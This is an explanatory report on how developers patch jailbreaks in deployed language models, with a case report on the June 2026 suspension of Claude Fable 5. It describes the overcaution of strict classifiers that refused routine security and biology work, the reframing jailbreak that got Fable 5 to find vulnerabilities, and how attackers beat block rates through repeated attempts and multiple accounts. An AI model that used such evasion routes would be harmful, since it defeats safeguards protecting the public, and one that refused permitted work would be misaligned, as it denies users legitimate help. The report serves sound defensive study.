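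Steering for other purposes can also make jailbreaks easier. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested steering meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests or to produce answers in a particular data format, and found that it made jailbreaks succeed more often. A developer who uses steering to undo false refusals caused by an earlier fix should rerun the original attacks.

*CounterSteer* (2026) reports fitting a steering defence to a new model in one day, with negligible delay to the model's answers. The defence targets indirect prompt injection and changes activations only where the model reads text returned by a tool, such as a web page. For prompt injection, this condition is more clear-cut than whether a request is harmful, because the software already tracks which text came from outside.

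The research literature appears to contain no account of a developer using activation steering to fix a jailbreak in a deployed product. Anthropic and OpenAI do read internal signals to detect harmful answers, which carries less risk than changing them. A false alarm from a detector affects one request, and the developer can send that request to a second classifier before blocking it. A badly chosen steering vector can lower the quality of answers for some time before anyone notices.

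### Training the weights further

Changing the weights could in principle fix a weakness in the model itself, while the other methods work around it. In the simplest approach, further refusal training, the developer pairs each prompt that got through with a refusal and trains the model on the pairs. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for new attacks on the current model and trains it to resist the ones that work. Latent adversarial training searches for disturbances to the model's internal signals instead of prompts, and trains the model to behave well despite them.

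The circuit breakers method trains the model to send the internal signals that normally lead to a harmful answer in an unrelated direction. The idea is that many different jailbreaks must produce similar signals to cause similar harm, so disrupting those signals should stop unfamiliar jailbreaks too. The adapted attacks by Nasr and colleagues also got past circuit breakers, so the model could evidently still produce harmful answers.

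Training on reported attacks can also fix too little. *Patcher* (2026) notes that repairs made by fine-tuning tend to overfit the single reported case, so the symptom is suppressed but the underlying fault reappears in other contexts. The paper covers backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants in a model during training. Overfitting could easily be worse for jailbreaks, since they may not have one definite cause as backdoors do.

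A model often refuses a plain harmful request but answers the same request inside a jailbreak. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use consistency training to make a model treat the two prompts alike. One version trains the model to give the same answer to both, and another trains it to have the same internal signals just before it answers. Both made Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model then in commercial use, less susceptible to jailbreaks, and the answer-based version worked better.

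Consistency training uses the model's own answer to the plain request as the target, so nobody has to write new refusals. It also avoids the problem of stale data, as Irpan and colleagues call it. Developers often reuse training answers written by an older model, which can reduce a newer model's abilities and teach it rules that the developer has since changed. When Irpan and colleagues ran experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, training on old answers generally did worse than training on fresh ones. A hurried fix that reuses old refusal data could cause the same harm. Consistency training can't help, though, if the model already answers the plain request instead of refusing it.

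Shah and colleagues tried the method on five reasoning models, with only about 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts for each. In the version based on internal signals, training reduces the sum of

‖h(jailbreak) − h₀(plain request)‖²

over all layers, at roughly the last six pieces of text before the model starts its reasoning. Here h₀ comes from a frozen copy of the original model. When the sum is small, the model goes into its answer in nearly the same state as if the user had asked plainly.

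On a fixed set of attacks, this brought the success rate to 4% or less on four of the five models. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each defended one. The attacker succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the undefended models, but almost never against three of the defended ones. The answer-based version held up much less reliably, the reverse of what Irpan and colleagues found. The likely reason is that a reasoning model writes hundreds or thousands of words before it answers, and the answer-based version has to train on all of them.

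These are some of the best results for a weight change, and unusually, the tests included an attacker that adapts. A developer could realistically produce a hundred examples in the first days of an incident by generating variants of the published technique. The models lost only a few points on MMLU, but tests like MMLU missed the false refusals that Canesse and colleagues found. A different attacker might also do better. In the same paper, neither version withstood an attacker trained to carry out prompt injections against Gemma 4 E4B, one of the smaller models.

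### Small add-on patches

Shah and colleagues did not retrain all the weights. They used a low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA, which leaves a model's large tables of weights untouched and adds a small correction to each:

W' = W + BA

If W is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, it holds almost 17 million. B can be a single column of 4,096 numbers and A a single row of 4,096, so multiplying them produces a correction the same size as W from 8,192 numbers. Adding columns to B and rows to A allows more complicated corrections. The developer can store the adapter as a separate file and stop loading it if something goes wrong.

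A learned prefix is an even smaller patch. It goes in front of the user's text like an extra instruction, but consists of numbers found by training instead of words. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that developers ship such prefixes between major releases, as software companies ship patches. They trained each prefix to make a model imitate a safer one, and compared it with adapters for reducing toxic language in Llama 2 7B.

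| Patch | Share of the model's size | Training time | Extra running time | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapter | 0.59% | 2.3 hours | 24% | 73% |
| Smallest adapter | 0.04% | 2.0 hours | 22.5% | 69% |
| Learned prefix | 0.003% | 1.7 hours | 2.5% | 69% |

The prefix also cut successful attacks on three overly compliant models to about the level of the safer models they imitated, including under adaptive attacks. A fixed instruction to answer safely helped only modestly. But the method needs a safer model to imitate, which may not exist if the exploit is new and works on every model the developer has. Llama 2 is also very old, and the training would take much longer on a leading model.

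Patches can interfere with one another. Arif and colleagues trained one prefix against toxicity and another against gender bias, then tried to combine them. The toxicity prefix alone reduced the rate of toxic output from 100% to 43%. Averaging the two prefixes brought the rate back to 100%, and training the second on top of the first left it at 83%. The best method trained a single prefix on toxicity and then on bias, with half of the toxicity examples mixed into the second stage, but the rate still rose to 58%. A developer who responds to each incident with a separate patch could therefore undo earlier fixes. Keeping one patch and retraining it on all known attacks after each incident would be safer.

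The bias prefix used alone sharply reduced the quality of the text, even though it appeared to eliminate toxic output completely. Any fix that damages a model enough will reduce harmful answers, so the developer has to read some of the ordinary answers too.

### Why full retraining takes weeks

A full update takes weeks even if a patch takes two hours to train, partly because the developer is training a much larger model for many purposes at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on ideal answers, then has it write answers and rewards the better ones according to several criteria. The company tests many small changes to this process separately before combining them into one model.

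The combined model then goes through automated tests of ability and behaviour, hands-on use by experts, safety tests and a trial with a small share of users. OpenAI also has red teams attack its leading models. In an emergency, a developer could skip some of these steps to replace a model with a known fault sooner, but the new model could have faults that the skipped steps would have caught.

Even the full process can miss a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. This wasn't a jailbreak, but it shows how retraining can go wrong. Several changes that had each looked beneficial apparently combined to weaken the reward that had limited flattery. The automated tests and the user trial both looked good, and OpenAI proceeded with the release although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. It later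 edited the system prompt as a stopgap while it restored the previous model. The restoration took about 24 hours.

Retraining can bring back old jailbreaks because the same weights hold the new behaviour and the refusals learned earlier, so changing them for one purpose can disturb the other. It is therefore worth rerunning old jailbreaks on each new model, as OpenAI does. *CSULoRA* (2026) proposes correcting adapters after training by removing the part that weakens safety behaviour. Retraining also causes new false refusals if the model, like a hastily trained classifier, learns the wording of its training examples instead of the intent behind them.

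Arif and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers typically release major versions once or twice a year. Leading developers now release much more often, so they may have to wait only a month or two to ship a fix in the next model's weights.

### Comparing the fixes

The table below covers hosted models, and the times include basic testing. The times for steering and add-on patches are estimates, because the experiments did not include a public release. Being able to undo a fix easily is particularly important in the first days, when the fix is most likely to be wrong.

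| Fix | Time to ship | Breadth | Side effects | Ease of undoing | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | Minutes to hours | Wide in principle, but uneven across subjects and weak against persistent attackers | More refusals of harmless requests, little loss of ability | Very easy: restore the old text | Moderate: several tests, mostly on small models |
| Retrained classifier | About a day to several weeks | Good on variants of known attacks, weaker on new kinds | Blocks some harmless requests near the forbidden subject | Easy if the old version is still running | Strongest: benchmarks and live traffic, though adapted attacks beat several detectors |
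| Activation steering | Probably days | Depends on the direction; capping affects mainly jailbreaks that use a character | Refusals of similar harmless requests, sometimes a large loss of ability | Easy: switch it off | Weak: open-weight models only, no documented use as a jailbreak fix in a product |
| Learned prefix | Probably days | Limited to the harms in its training | Interferes with other prefixes, can damage text quality | Easy: remove it | Weak: mainly one study of small, older models |
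| Low-rank adapter | Probably days to weeks | Good in one study, even against attacks that adapt | Small loss of ability, possible loss of earlier refusals | Easy while it is a separate file | Moderate: promising results on small models |
| Full retraining | Weeks to months | Potentially the widest | Can bring back old faults and create new refusals | Slow: about a day in OpenAI's case | Moderate: large gains between released models, but hard to trace to one change |

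## Red-team tests of safeguards before and after a fix

Most experiments on fixes use small models or a stored set of attacks, while red-team testers attack the whole system around a commercial model and keep changing their approach until something works. They mainly report how long they took to find a jailbreak and how much it unlocked. A developer can repeat the test after changing its safeguards to see whether the change helped, but this only works if the testers and rules stay roughly the same, and they rarely do.

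In December 2025, the UK government reported that the time its AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to hours, although the institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Xander Davies describes some models for which the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. It took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Davies found almost no link between how capable a model is and how well it resists jailbreaks, and attributes the gains to engineering work. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

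### Anthropic's tests of four classifier systems

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published results for four versions of the classifiers that guard Anthropic's models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Paid outsiders tried to find a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist based on an unguarded model's answer. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. An attack that worked on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability". The last column below counts attacks that worked on all eight.

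| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The exchange classifier was built to fix weaknesses that testers had found in the 2025 design. It cut the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities from 19 to 9 per million attempts. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company has tested.

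These are good results, but the counts are small. If the final system had been no better than the 2025 design, testers would have found about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a one-in-three chance of finding none. They would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability. Both probabilities treat attempts as independent, which is only roughly true. However, the attacks on the final system were probably better than those on the first two, because Anthropic had by then given the testers practice questions with the grading checklists and raised the reward for universal jailbreaks.

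Results also depend on who is testing. The paid outsiders found no universal jailbreak in the third system, but expert testers outside that programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system's count of zero might not hold under similar testing.

The number of hours is also a rough estimate, which Anthropic derived from usage logs by counting five-minute blocks. Sharma and colleagues used a similar method in 2025, checked it against a survey of testers, and got 4,720 hours with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The same relative uncertainty would put the 2026 figure between about 1,200 and 2,700 hours.

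Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can act as jailbreaks. Even the best classifier won't protect anything if someone has connected or configured it wrongly.

### The UK institute's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI also had a configuration problem in April 2026. Before the release of GPT-5.5, the AI Security Institute tested the model's cybersecurity safeguards and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious request the company had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model worked as an agent.

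OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. But the version it gave the institute for retesting had a configuration issue, so the institute couldn't verify that the final setup worked. Other outside testers checked the launch configuration, and OpenAI writes that this configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from their campaigns. That doesn't establish that it blocked the institute's. Someone should have confirmed that the test version matched the one users would get. This check is easy to skip in the days before a release or during an incident.

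The institute tested GPT-5.6, released in July, in several rounds. It reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system in response, and the institute attacked it again. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, often within hours. Some worked on long agentic tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and they appeared not to reduce the model's hacking ability on public benchmarks. These findings come from OpenAI's own system card, and a company has little reason to exaggerate its product's weaknesses.

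The institute had much more information than an ordinary attacker. It could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that decides whether to block an answer, and it could see live how the classifiers labelled each attempt. In earlier biology tests, OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards and account enforcement so that the institute could probe parts of the system separately. Such access helps a developer find weaknesses quickly, but an outsider would probably need longer than the recorded times.

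OpenAI's figure of six hours and Anthropic's of 1,700 come from different kinds of tests, so they don't show that Anthropic's safeguards are hundreds of times stronger. Paid outsiders without inside information attacked Anthropic's weapons safeguards, while government specialists attacked OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards. Cybersecurity is probably harder to protect, because so much legitimate work looks like an attack and the classifiers have to let it through.

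### OpenAI's retest loop

When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tests the jailbreak again. Before the launch of GPT-5.6, four private red-team organisations reported jailbreaks to OpenAI for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI first checked whether a reported technique produced forbidden answers to several different requests. It then ran the technique on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two benchmarks of longer hacking tasks, to see whether the jailbroken model could still complete them. A technique that gets past the safeguards but leaves the model unable to finish a task is less urgent. OpenAI says it mitigated all four organisations' findings before launch.

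OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years of computing on one A100 chip. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the best jailbreak it found, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under the same jailbreak. After OpenAI changed the safeguards in response, it solved none.

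This is a clear before-and-after measurement. The check with blocking switched off is a good idea because a low score could otherwise be due to the jailbreak making the model worse at hacking.

### Whether the fixes held against variants

The GPT-5.6 card doesn't show that the fixes held against variants. The fall from 10% to zero applies to one attack, and OpenAI's work on the institute's reports covered the specific jailbreaks in them. The institute's repeated success in finding jailbreaks is the closest thing to a test of variants. That result is discouraging, although OpenAI doesn't report how closely each round's jailbreaks resembled the ones it had just fixed. It is also unsurprising, because attackers who adapt their methods have beaten many published defences.

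The September card for GPT-6 Astra gives better evidence. OpenAI reran previously reported cyber jailbreaks and tried systematic variations of established attacks. Neither produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench. The four private red-team organisations that tested Astra found no jailbreak that both unlocked forbidden behaviour and kept enough of the model's ability to meet OpenAI's criteria.

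Astra is a new model with much stronger refusal training, which may be why the old jailbreaks failed, so its results can't show whether the July fixes would have held on GPT-5.6. Counting only finished exploits could also miss cases where the model gave useful help without completing the task. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found and then mitigated more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. Its testers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which made the jailbreaks easier to find.

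OpenAI puts one measured part of the Astra search at 200,000 GPU hours. This figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models, and the attackers had become more efficient, so it doesn't mean OpenAI searched less thoroughly than it did for GPT-5.6.

Retesting old jailbreaks also doesn't show how often stronger safeguards block harmless requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. The safeguards clearly improved, but many biologists would notice the extra refusals.

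### What a 99% block rate means

An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a safeguard with a 99% block rate, like that of the retrained Fable 5 classifier, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The table gives the chance for other block rates and numbers of attempts.

| Block rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
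| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Each additional nine in the block rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to succeed. OpenAI's test of Astra against attackers who adapt during a conversation accounts for repeated attempts. The attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

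In practice, repeating a failed prompt often achieves little, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed on much more than 1% of later attempts. The table is a rough guide to the effect of persistence and can't predict a particular attacker's success rate.

Account bans limit the number of attempts an attacker can make from each account. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the developer bans an account after five blocked requests. An attacker then has a 1 − 0.99⁵ chance of success with each account, or 4.9%, and needs about 20 accounts on average. Opening that many is easy if each requires only an email address, but difficult if each requires proof of identity.

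A strict rule like this would also ban many security professionals, so OpenAI sometimes asks a user to apply for its trusted-access programme instead. It can also make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it rates as higher risk. If that cut an attacker's success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1% after the first five attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would fall from 63% to about 14%. An attacker can avoid some of these restrictions by spreading the work over several accounts, and OpenAI includes this tactic in its threat model for Astra.

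Long attacks give the developer more chances to block them. OpenAI expects serious help with a cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each of 50 steps, with a 1% success rate per attempt, would need about 5,000 attempts and, under the five-block rule, roughly 1,000 accounts. OpenAI argues that the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of exchanges if each one needs its own jailbreak, but this is true only if a block wipes out earlier progress. If the attacker can retry the same step, the effort rises in proportion to the number of steps, which may still be enough to make most people give up.

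Testers concentrate on finding a universal jailbreak because it removes most of this work. But even a good one can fail over a long task. If it gets past the safeguards at 99% of steps and a single block ends the attempt, it will complete a 200-step task only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). The success rate of OpenAI's best automated attack fell from 83% to 10% when the company turned blocking on. Safeguards that caught only about one step in a hundred could have produced a drop of that size if the tasks were about 200 steps long.

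Monitoring after the fact also helps against long attacks, because staff who discover a successful jailbreak the next day can still interrupt a hacking campaign that would have taken weeks.

### Testers and real attackers

A red-team test can't establish how often real attackers succeed, because that depends on how many people are trying, how skilled they are and how soon the developer bans them, none of which the test measures. Inside information makes the testers' job easier than a real attacker's. But testers are few and their contracts end, while real attackers can share what they learn and continue for as long as the model is available. The developer's logs are a better source, though only for the attacks that someone recognises.

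The time a tester needs to find a jailbreak also matters less once an exploit is public. The institute took six hours to develop its jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but anyone with a copy could have used it in minutes. After a technique is published, a more useful test for the developer is to have people with ordinary skills try it on the live system, then have experts try to get it working again after the fix.

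Each result applies only to the version the testers attacked. Developers keep changing their classifiers and instructions after launch, and any of those changes could reopen an old weakness. OpenAI said in July that it would keep its automated red-teaming running continuously while GPT-5.6 was in use. Cunningham and colleagues also recommend regular tests by people, because a developer that relies only on automated benchmarks may end up with safeguards that work on little beyond those benchmarks.

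## Case report: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, three days after launching it, because the US government had learned of a jailbreak and imposed export controls. The model stayed offline until July 1. This is the best-documented response to a jailbreak, but almost everything the public knows about the technique comes from Anthropic, an expert it consulted, and officials, most of whom were unnamed.

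### A launch with strict safeguards

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies that use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback.

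Anthropic made the classifiers strict so that it could release the model sooner. It wanted them to block clearly harmful cybersecurity requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. It also made the safety margin much wider than at any earlier launch. The average rate of fallbacks was low, but it varied widely between users. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that the system sent his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to the weaker model.

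Tests before the launch went well but did not rule out a jailbreak. Outside participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A partner also sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, some using 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to investigate new jailbreaks.

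The US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic says officials explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). But relations between the two were poor. Months earlier, the Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Officials had also lost trust in how Anthropic chose the organisations that could use its restricted models. Those organisations included a telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

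### From a private report to a global shutdown

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 soon after its release and found a way to get it to identify software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

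On Friday, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The two sides disagree about what happened next. A source close to Anthropic says in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first denied there was a real issue. According to Fortune (2026), Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making a bad decision.

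Both accounts could be mostly true. Anthropic may have been willing to work on a fix but unwilling to withdraw the model in the meantime. The fix took more than two weeks, so an official who wanted the technique stopped that day would have heard such an offer as a refusal.

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that it was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence to export a particular product. Under US rules, giving a foreign national access counts as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.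 Its other models stayed available.

### The government's reasons

Amazon was a credible source for the report because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had a financial reason not to exaggerate. A senior White House official said that the National Security Agency had verified the findings, according to a Politico report relayed by We Got This Covered. Anthropic had also been telling the public for two months that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards.

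Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the public case made by David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from what Anthropic treated as a cyberweapon, and that this was clearly serious. He said the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had declined. Sacks found this odd for a company that says it puts safety first.

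Uncertainty is also a good argument for the suspension. On that Friday, nobody could be sure that the same technique wouldn't work for more dangerous tasks. Because the government could reverse a shutdown but not a serious cyberattack, taking the model offline for a weekend to find out might have been reasonable. But this argument gets weaker as evidence comes in, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted eighteen days.

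Some of the officials' claims went much further. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. If true, this would largely settle the dispute in the government's favour, but it doesn't match anything Anthropic or its outside expert has described. Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order nor the reason for it.

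In July, a member of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law didn't require them to.

The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The suspicion would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose approved users didn't need a jailbreak to get help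 finding vulnerabilities. It would also mean that improving Fable's classifiers could not have fully addressed the government's concerns.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic mainly argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. At least eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

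But Anthropic ran this comparison itself and describes it only for the examples in the report. Many of those vulnerabilities were already public, so the weaker models may have learned about them in training. Matching Fable 5 on known flaws doesn't show that they could match it on difficult new ones, where models of its class are supposed to have the advantage. A better test would apply the technique to unfamiliar code with hard-to-find flaws and compare Fable 5's results with Opus 4.8's.

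Anthropic's account also changed slightly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic first mentioned the exploit demonstration in its June 30 account. The demonstration may have been trivial, but it was the detail most likely to worry an official, and leaving it out made the finding sound less serious.

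Anthropic also objected to the precedent. It believes every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so if one were enough to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people can use, no developer could release a leading model. That seems right if any jailbreak can trigger a recall. The argument is weaker against a rule based on severity, and Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

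### The expert who read the report

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She co-wrote the international standards for handling software vulnerabilities and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report.

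According to Moussouris, the researchers used a mix of open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary maintenance. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris considers this the everyday work of defending software and thinks Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at that work.

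Moussouris's test scripts and Anthropic's "exploit demonstration" may well be the same thing, because a script that checks a repair often has to try the attack that the repair is meant to stop. As Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2026) pointed out, attackers can also benefit from a model that repairs code, because the model has to find a flaw before repairing it. They can run the same process on other people's open-source code. Moussouris is probably right that defenders gain more from it overall, but what the researchers obtained can be both "ordinary defensive work" and "useful to attackers".

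On Monday, June 15, dozens of security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised it, and about 100 people eventually signed. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that they already used other models for this work every day. They also noted that the order did not restrict comparable OpenAI products, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that they also argued that taking the best tools from defenders is dangerous because Chinese open-weight models are only months behind.

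The letter is useful evidence about which tools security professionals already have, but it provides little evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. The letter is also in some tension with Anthropic's statement two weeks later that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

### Claims that depend on an interested party

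Several of the most important claims come from someone with a stake in the outcome.

| Claim | Who made it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The technique opened the model's full hacking abilities | Officials | Anthropic and Moussouris describe something much smaller |
| The National Security Agency verified Amazon's findings | An unnamed White House official | No published assessment, and the findings could be both real and minor |
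| Anthropic refused to fix the problem | Sacks and unnamed officials | A source close to Anthropic denies it |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | Moussouris and the letter's signatories agree, without a published test |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | No published test by anyone else |
| The government's own testers consider the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | No published statement by the testers |

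Anthropic's last claim is that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. Anthropic doesn't say that they checked the 99% figure. A verdict from CAISI would normally carry a lot of weight, but this one was worded by the company under examination, when both it and the government wanted to end the dispute.

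The verdict is also surprising because it covers the old safeguards. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was the part of the department that does such assessments. If CAISI already thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong on June 12, it is hard to see why the department acted. CAISI may have reached this view later, or thought the safeguards strong but inadequate for so capable a model. Only publishing CAISI's results would resolve this.

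### Eighteen days of negotiation

Talks began on Saturday, June 13. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross represented the government on calls with an Anthropic co-founder and the company's head of public policy, according to Quartz (2026). By Sunday the company's senior technical staff were in Washington. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had stalled by Tuesday, with the controls still in place. According to press accounts they cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

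By the end of the week, the two sides were reportedly discussing a framework for judging which jailbreaks are serious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that on June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

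The version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense for an export control, because the government could vet a short list of organisations but not Fable's users, who could be anyone. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, mentioned an evaluation of "diversion risks". This export-control term refers to a product reaching people who shouldn't have it, and covers more than jailbreaks.

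### How the fix worked

Anthropic fixed the problem by training a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company worked on the fix with the government, Amazon and other partners. Anthropic says the rare attempts the classifier misses may still produce some information, but nothing detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8.

The fix sends attackers to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, but Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's own test. For the examples in the report, an attacker might therefore lose very little. The fix mainly helps if the technique could also get Fable 5 to do something that Opus 4.8 can't. That possibility is worth guarding against, but Anthropic's published comparison left it open.

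The fallback makes a strict classifier less disruptive, because a user whose harmless request is flagged usually gets a weaker answer instead of none, and knows why. But Fable's users were paying for the stronger model, and the weaker answer may not be good enough for difficult code.

Anthropic classed the technique as minor, but it was hard to block without affecting legitimate work. The researchers had made their requests look like normal maintenance, so a classifier could stop them only by also flagging normal maintenance more often. Anthropic acknowledged the extra false positives in coding and debugging but gave no figure for them, which makes the 99% block rate difficult to judge.

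Moussouris had predicted this, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that it happened. She says most organisations that need help with security will never qualify for Mythos, so they get the weaker model whenever a defensive request triggers the classifier. She also expects other US developers to make their safeguards too sensitive, to avoid facing export controls themselves. This is plausible, but she gives no examples from other companies.

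### The safeguards loosen

Anthropic spent the next two months reducing false positives, first in biology. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic says this allowed it to release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise classifier. The biology blocks were unrelated to Amazon's report.

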